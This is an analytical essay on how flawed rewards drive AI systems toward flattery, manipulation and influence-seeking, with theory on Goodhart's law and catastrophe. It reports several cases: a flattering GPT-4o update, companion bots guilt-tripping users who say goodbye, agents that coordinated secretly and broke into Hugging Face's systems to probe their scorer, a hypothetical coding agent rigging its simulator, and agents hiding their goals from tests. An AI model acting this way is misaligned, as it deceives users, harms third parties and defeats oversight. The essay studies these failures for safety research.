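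A milder case occurred with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had started flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in small trials liked it and OpenAI released it. OpenAI's account supports Williams and colleagues on the direction of the effect, but it doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because OpenAI had changed several things at once.

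### Companions that discourage goodbyes

Companion apps offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, and most earn more the longer people stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six of these apps respond when someone says goodbye. In each of 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and examined the reply.

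Replies counted as manipulative if, for example, they made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, or acted out physically holding the user back. The rate was 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.ai and 13.5% at Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. It was zero at the sixth app, Flourish, a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation. De Freitas and colleagues had expected a lower rate there.

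They then tested whether such replies work. After a 15-minute chat, 1,161 people sent a farewell to a chatbot and received either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. Participants could then leave or continue. On average, those who got the polite goodbye sent 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds, while those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.60 and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four manipulative replies led to averages of between 0.93 and 1.59 further messages.

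People mostly sent these extra messages out of curiosity or, where the chatbot was needy or controlling, annoyance. Few did so out of enjoyment. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about three quarters of the people repeated that they wanted to leave. A company that counted messages would have recorded these exchanges as a success. The chatbot did influence its users, but by keeping them in conversations they had just said they wanted to end. That influence may not have lasted. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to stop using an app and to speak badly of it.

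It is much less clear why the apps behave this way. Their operators may have instructed the chatbots to keep people talking, or trained them on engagement. The tested characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai were popular ones, many of them probably written by users who like clingy or domineering characters. Or the underlying models may be imitating how people in fiction say goodbye. Training on engagement is not a sufficient explanation. The company behind Chai published a method in 2023 for selecting replies that keep people talking, yet Chai had the lowest rate of this behaviour among the five apps.

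The audit therefore shows that commercial chatbots use influence in ways that do not serve their users, but it does not show that any of them learned to pursue influence as a goal. If the operator's purpose was to keep people on the app, the chatbots may have worked as intended.

### The Hugging Face incident

These chatbots controlled only a conversation. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cyber-security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

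METR judged that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. On that reading, the agents wanted access because it could help them learn about their score, and they were not trying to maximise it. Nobody had rewarded them for the amount of access they had. An observer who counted only the agents and the systems they reached might still have concluded that they were trying to control as much as possible.

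If METR is right, the agents took over Hugging Face's systems for the sake of a test score, not because influence had become an end in itself. The incident still counts against the argument that cheating on a measure is self-limiting, because Hugging Face had no part in the test. Like the bystander in Yang and colleagues' grids, the company suffered because of someone else's objective, and it would have suffered just as much if the agents had valued access for its own sake.

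The motive is also the hardest part to establish. Investigators can see which systems an agent entered, but must infer why, partly from what it wrote, which may be unreliable. When Williams and colleagues let a chatbot trained on user approval reason privately before it replied, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, even in cases designed to make that implausible. Agents might likewise write that they want to understand a scorer when training has given them some other disposition. Actions are better evidence, and METR's explanation would be incomplete if agents kept their access after learning how the scoring worked, or extended it to systems unrelated to the scoring.

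### An experiment to separate the motives

Researchers could test this with something like the maintenance agent. They would first train it on repairs where access to more systems usually helps. Then they would give it repairs it could complete with its existing access, tell it so, and attach a penalty to further access.

Because enrolling a useless server takes time away from repairs, we can measure how much the agent values enrolling it, not just whether it does. Suppose that each repair earns 5 points and takes ten minutes, and that enrolling a useless server takes two. The agent then gives up one repair for every five servers, or 1 point per server. If it keeps enrolling them and understands the trade, it must value each at 1 point or more. If it stops once a server takes five minutes, it values each at less than 2.5 points. An agent that wants access only for repairs would enrol none,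 however little time each took.

Researchers would also have to vary what the agent knows about its score, since agents like those in the July incident might acquire access to learn about the scoring. The table shows what three kinds of agent should do.

| Situation | Wants access for repairs | Wants access for its score | Wants access for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further access helps with repairs | Takes it | Takes it | Takes it |
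| Further access does not help with repairs, but could reveal or change how the managers score the agent | Declines | Takes it | Takes it |
| Further access does not help with repairs, and the agent knows the scoring rule and cannot change its score | Declines | Declines | Takes it |

Only the last situation distinguishes an agent that wants access for itself from both of the others. The published experiments mostly resemble the situations above it. Keys and Chests comes closest to the last one, since surplus keys could affect the agent's score only by wasting time, but people had no way to tell that agent anything.

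Even in the last situation, an agent might take useless access for other reasons. It may be following a habit, as Gopher probably was, or mistakenly treating the access as useful. Shah and colleagues attribute a failure to an agent's goals only if the agent is capable of doing the right thing, which they would test by checking whether a little more training or a better prompt corrects the failure. An agent that stops after two or three useless servers was probably mistaken. An agent might also take a spare in case it loses a server it needs, so the researchers would have to guarantee that it can't lose any.

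Christiano's influence-seeker would decline the useless servers while it suspected a test. Researchers could check whether their test detects such an agent by deliberately training one to value access and giving it a reason to hide this. If that agent passed as harmless, a pass by other agents would be little evidence that they were harmless.

The experiment would also need many runs, because taking useless access may be as rare as power-seeking was in SysAdmin. If agents took access in 5% of runs when it was useful and 1% when it was useless, researchers would need about 280 runs in each situation to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

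## Does greater capability make the failure worse?

An agent that wants more access than its job requires can do little harm if it is bad at getting it. But agents are improving, and a flawed measure that is harmless in a weak agent may be harmful in a strong one. Mathematical work shows that optimising a flawed measure harder can undo the good it did at first. Under the conditions of one recent theorem, a capable enough agent would cause a catastrophe, but counts of influence meet only some of those conditions.

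### Why true reward rises and then falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy harder eventually lowers the true reward in small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees. In each environment, they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then trained agents on each proxy at rising levels of *optimisation pressure*, meaning how strictly an agent picks the actions that score best instead of acting at random. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as the pressure increased. Because the rewards were random, this figure does not estimate the rate in real tasks, but it suggests that the pattern is common without being inevitable.

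The explanation is geometric. We can describe a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The points an agent can reach form a solid with flat faces, and every reward function has a direction in which it grows fastest. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction raises both. Once the agent hits a face, it can't continue in that direction, so it moves along the face towards a higher proxy reward, which may lower the true reward.

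Suppose the maintenance agent has ten hours a day to divide between enrolling systems and making repairs. An hour of enrolling is worth 1 to the company and an hour of repairs is worth 3, but the agent's score gives 2 for enrolling and 1 for repairs. If the agent starts idle, it raises its score fastest by adding two hours of enrolling for every hour of repairs. When all ten hours are in use, it spends 6.7 on enrolling and 3.3 on repairs, and both its score and its value to the company are 16.7. After that, it can raise its score only by moving hours from repairs to enrolling. It ends up enrolling all day, which scores 20 but is worth only 10 to the company. The agent's value can therefore fall from its peak and still leave the company better off than an idle agent would.

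Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping training in time. The designer needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the two directions. The rule stops training when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its gain in its own best direction. In the example the angle is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 71% of the best gain. The gain drops to 32% as soon as the agent runs out of hours, so training stops there. If the managers had wrongly assumed an angle of at most 10 degrees, the threshold would have been 17%, and the agent would have gone on to give up all its repairs.

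With a correct θ, the rule prevented the fall in every experiment. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ would start to fall. If the company had really valued enrolling at 3 and repairs at 1, the agent would have stopped at 23.3 when it could have reached 30.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can find the breaking point in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI should therefore limit optimisation on principle. This seems too pessimistic for the managers of one network, who can sometimes measure what they really want, at some expense, and use the results to estimate θ. The argument is more plausible for a system with thousands of uses. Better measures also help. Karwowski and colleagues report that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found the same rise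 and fall when they trained language models on a learned reward, but that the fall was gentler when the reward came from a larger model with more training data.

### When a few errors are enormous

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually limit optimisation by penalising departures from the model's original behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty can fail completely if the errors in the measure have a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential.

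The earlier example of a miscounting register shows the difference. Versions of the maintenance agent ran 6 servers on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the register's errors also had a standard deviation of 1. The table compares normal errors, which have a light tail, with heavy-tailed errors that have the same standard deviation and a density proportional to 1/(1 + x²)².

| Count on the register | Servers actually run, on average, if errors are normal | Servers actually run, on average, if errors are heavy-tailed |
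|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| 12 | 9.0 | 6.8 |

With heavy-tailed errors, a version that shows 12 on the register is probably an ordinary one with a large miscount. At a count of 26, the average true value would be about 6.2, barely better than choosing a version at random. Kwa and colleagues prove a general form of this result for errors that are independent of the true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than it does. They call this outcome "catastrophic", meaning that optimisation ends up achieving nothing, not that it does harm.

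The penalty fails for a similar reason. Suppose a trick is worth a million points, and training makes a model go from using it once in a billion tasks to once in a thousand. The model's average score rises by about 1,000. Its behaviour has hardly changed, so the standard penalty, KL divergence, is only about 0.013 before weighting.

Kwa and colleagues looked for such errors in two open-source reward models, programs that score a language model's answers. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for text with extreme scores and found little to exploit. A model that used their best find 1% of the time would have incurred a penalty of about 13 and gained only about 0.02 in average reward.

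A light tail guarantees a good outcome only if the error is also independent of the true value. A reader of an earlier forum post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, objected that independence is implausible because a proxy usually behaves differently in different settings. Kwa and colleagues agree that real rewards seem to violate the assumption. If large errors occur only in mediocre cases, for example, a very high score may nearly always belong to a mediocre case, even with a light tail. The maintenance agent's errors are not independent either, because every server it enrols uses money that could have bought 100 test accounts.

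Nobody in this work tested counts of influence, so placing them in either class is an inference. Followers and stars are very unequally distributed, with a few accounts holding millions and most hardly any, but so is real influence. The result depends on whether the error has a heavier tail than real influence does. I think it often will where entries are easy to add. Someone can buy 100,000 stars almost as easily as 1,000, but real influence is limited by how much attention programmers have. In the hamlet ratings from Vietnam, by contrast, no single error could be large because every grade lay between 1 and 5.

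Limiting the score this way removes extreme errors but not the incentive behind them. If the managers capped the maintenance agent's count at ten, ten test accounts would score as well as ten servers and cost a hundredth as much.

### A theorem about catastrophe

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) go much further, arguing that a sufficiently capable agent will do serious harm if it pursues almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes without regard to how the agent brought them about. They also devised the three-state example, in which an agent stays in the wrong state, but here they try to establish when such mistakes become disastrous.

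In Marklund and colleagues' model, a designer gives an agent a proxy reward. The agent knows what every policy would lead to and follows the one with the highest expected proxy reward. The true reward of each outcome lies between −1 and 1. They define catastrophe by comparing two agents that know nothing about what people want.

An agent with an *uninformed policy* acts without any information about its surroundings. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network would probably fall over and stay down. The best uninformed policy earns V₀, roughly the value of the situation before anyone deployed an AI.

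The other agent has an *uninformed reward*. It understands its surroundings perfectly but pursues a goal unrelated to anything people want. For example, a superintelligent robot rewarded by an untrained network that scores its camera images might rearrange the world to produce whatever images the network happens to score highly. The best uninformed reward leads to an average true reward of V̄, which Marklund and colleagues expect to be far below V₀. They call an agent's performance catastrophic if its expected true reward is below a safety threshold V†. The designer can set V† anywhere from V̄ + σ/2 to V₀, where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward under the best uninformed reward.

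Their more practical example is a coding agent that runs the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards it for fewer outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so its code still passes. A less competent agent couldn't get its changes accepted. The company could correct this failure once it knew about it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance.

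Their main theorem sets a minimum on how much the proxy must tell the agent about the true reward. To reach the safety threshold, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) × [V† log₂(V†/q) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about it. Here q is V̄ + σ/2. The number p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face.

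The factor 1/p arises because the designer fixes the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If only one outcome in a million is reachable, naming a single safe outcome is almost useless. The designer needs something like a contingency plan with a million entries, so that whichever outcomes turn out to be reachable, the best-scoring one is safe.

### How large the requirement is

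Marklund and colleagues consider the requirement prohibitive. They suggest that describing one possible future for the coding agent might take terabytes of data, and that the plan might need millions or billions of them.

I find this estimate less convincing than the theorem, because the expression in brackets depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. In the paper's simplest case, safe outcomes have a reward of 1 and unsafe outcomes a reward of 0. If one outcome in a thousand is safe and the threshold is 0.5, the expression comes to about 4 bits. Even if only one outcome in a billion is attainable, the minimum is 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, much less than the text developers use to train a language model. Reaching terabytes per entry would require safe outcomes to be unimaginably rare. They may be that rare if every possible arrangement of the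 world counts as an outcome, since most arrangements contain no people. The theorem does not show which way of counting is right.

It also assumes that learning the true reward of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups whose members share the same true reward, and p becomes the highest chance of reaching any one group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p would stay small because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That is doubtful for broad groups. Many outcomes fit the description "the staff can log in and everything else is as it was", and a capable agent could nearly always bring about one of them. If p is close to 1, the minimum falls to a few bits. The practical question is whether people can define such a group without leaving loopholes.

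A third theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law, concerns agents with limited capability. However few bits the designer can provide, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure will give a result better than V₀. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes do better than others in the actual environment. The agent starts with an equal mixture of those policies and shifts it slightly towards the ones that score well. The law guarantees some improvement, which could be tiny, but it doesn't identify which proxy or how much pressure to choose. The agent is held back by the same kind of penalty that Kwa and colleagues found could fail. The two results are compatible because Goldilocks' law requires only that one suitable proxy exists, whereas the failure occurs with a proxy whose errors are heavy-tailed.

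The table compares the assumptions of the main theorem with a count of influence such as the maintenance agent's.

| Assumption | Does a count of influence meet it? |
|---|---|
| The objective scores only outcomes | Yes. The count shows how many systems the agent holds, not how it got them. |
| The objective is fixed | Only if the managers leave the score alone or the agent can stop them from changing it. |
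| The agent knows its surroundings and maximises exactly | No existing agent does, although a count is easier to raise than most objectives. |
| Pursuing an arbitrary goal is far worse than doing nothing | Doubtful in a closed network, where the worst result may be a long outage. It is more plausible for an agent that can act freely in the world. |
| The true rewards of different outcomes are independent | No. Controlling ten servers is worth about as much as controlling nine. |
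| What people value is unrelated to what the agent can achieve | Doubtful, since people build networks to make useful outcomes easy to achieve. |

If all of these assumptions held, a count that gives one point per system would fail the test by a wide margin, because it contains almost no information about what people want. But several do not hold, so the theorem doesn't establish that an agent maximising such a count would cause a catastrophe, or that the count is safe.

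Marklund and colleagues apply their results to any objective that today's training methods produce. But they acknowledge that developers usually stop training early and deploy a model that no longer learns and is not explicitly maximising anything. They leave open when such a model would behave as if it were maximising an objective. The theorem also does not cover cases where developers keep updating the objective as they watch the agent.

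### Weak and quantitative claims about extinction

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, distinguish two kinds of claim about human extinction. The *weak* claim is that almost any goal would lead to extinction if an agent pursued it to the extreme. A *quantitative* claim would state how much optimisation that takes and how the amount depends on the goal. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether even the weak claim is true. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart* points out that someone could accept the weak claim and still doubt that AI is dangerous, because they expect the necessary level of optimisation to be unreachable in practice.

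If each flawed goal becomes dangerous at its own level of optimisation, a better goal may have a much higher threshold, and people could keep improving the goal as agents improve. They would have less room to do so under the stronger claim that a single level is dangerous for almost every goal. The theorem of Marklund and colleagues is closer to the weaker claim, since it assumes exact maximisation and doesn't establish how much less optimisation would still be dangerous. The catastrophes it covers also need not involve extinction.

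Kovarik and colleagues doubt that theory can easily settle the question. They describe a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. It could rub out the chalk, build a helper, or persuade someone outside to act for it. A model that leaves out all such possibilities can't be used to test whether restrictions on an agent would hold. They argue that an informative model must include some way around restrictions, let the agent dismantle almost anything, and contain outcomes that represent extinction. It must also avoid treating ideas such as "human" and "harm" as ready-made labels, and its designers must have tried to make it realistic.

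Gridworlds don't meet these conditions. The 2026 model doesn't seem to either, because its outcomes are just items with rewards attached. A model that met every condition might be too complex to solve, and an experiment with a sufficiently powerful AI might cause the harm it was meant to test for. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that current scientific methods might not be able to detect the danger, if it exists. This is a reason not to treat the lack of a proof as evidence of safety, but it isn't evidence of danger. They say researchers might still make progress by studying parts of the problem separately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends a similar approach, arguing that each step from a first failure to extinction needs its own evidence, which greater capability alone does not provide.

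### Measurements across models

Experiments can test whether the failure grows with capability among existing agents. In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained agents of varying ability on flawed rewards in four simulated environments. The more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward, and sometimes the change was sudden. In a traffic simulation that rewarded average speed, larger networks learned to hold a car back on the slip road so that cars on the motorway didn't have to slow down. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, however, the most capable assistants trained on empowerment did the least harm to bystanders.

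No one in the work described here has run the equivalent test for influence. Researchers could give the maintenance job to a series of language models, from weak to strong, and score each on the number of systems it administers. They would also record the share of traffic each model could actually control, and how well the staff could work compared with having no agent. If the count rose with capability while control over traffic fell, the gap between count and influence would be growing. If control rose with capability while the staff's work suffered, the gap between influence and purpose would be growing. The results would support the catastrophe claim only if stronger models left the staff increasingly worse off than with no agent.

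The researchers would need a separate measure of capability, such as how well each model runs the network when its instructions describe exactly what the managers want. If a model does well on that test but harms the staff when scored on the count, its failure comes from competence, whereas a model that does badly on both may just be bad at running the network.

They should also vary the optimisation pressure on each model, for instance by having it propose 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 plans and carrying out the one with the highest predicted count. If the staff's results peaked at fewer plans for stronger models, managers would have to impose tighter limits with each new generation. The same runs would show whether the count's errors have a heavy tail.

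One way to test the claim about bits would be to let the managers correct the score each time it led to harm. If the number of corrections needed rose steeply with capability, specifying a safe objective in advance would start to look impractical. If a few corrections were enough for every model, that would count against the claim, at least for a single network.

None of these measurements could rule out a sudden change in models more capable than the strongest one tested. Assuming that a favourable trend continues for a much more capable agent would risk another extremal failure.
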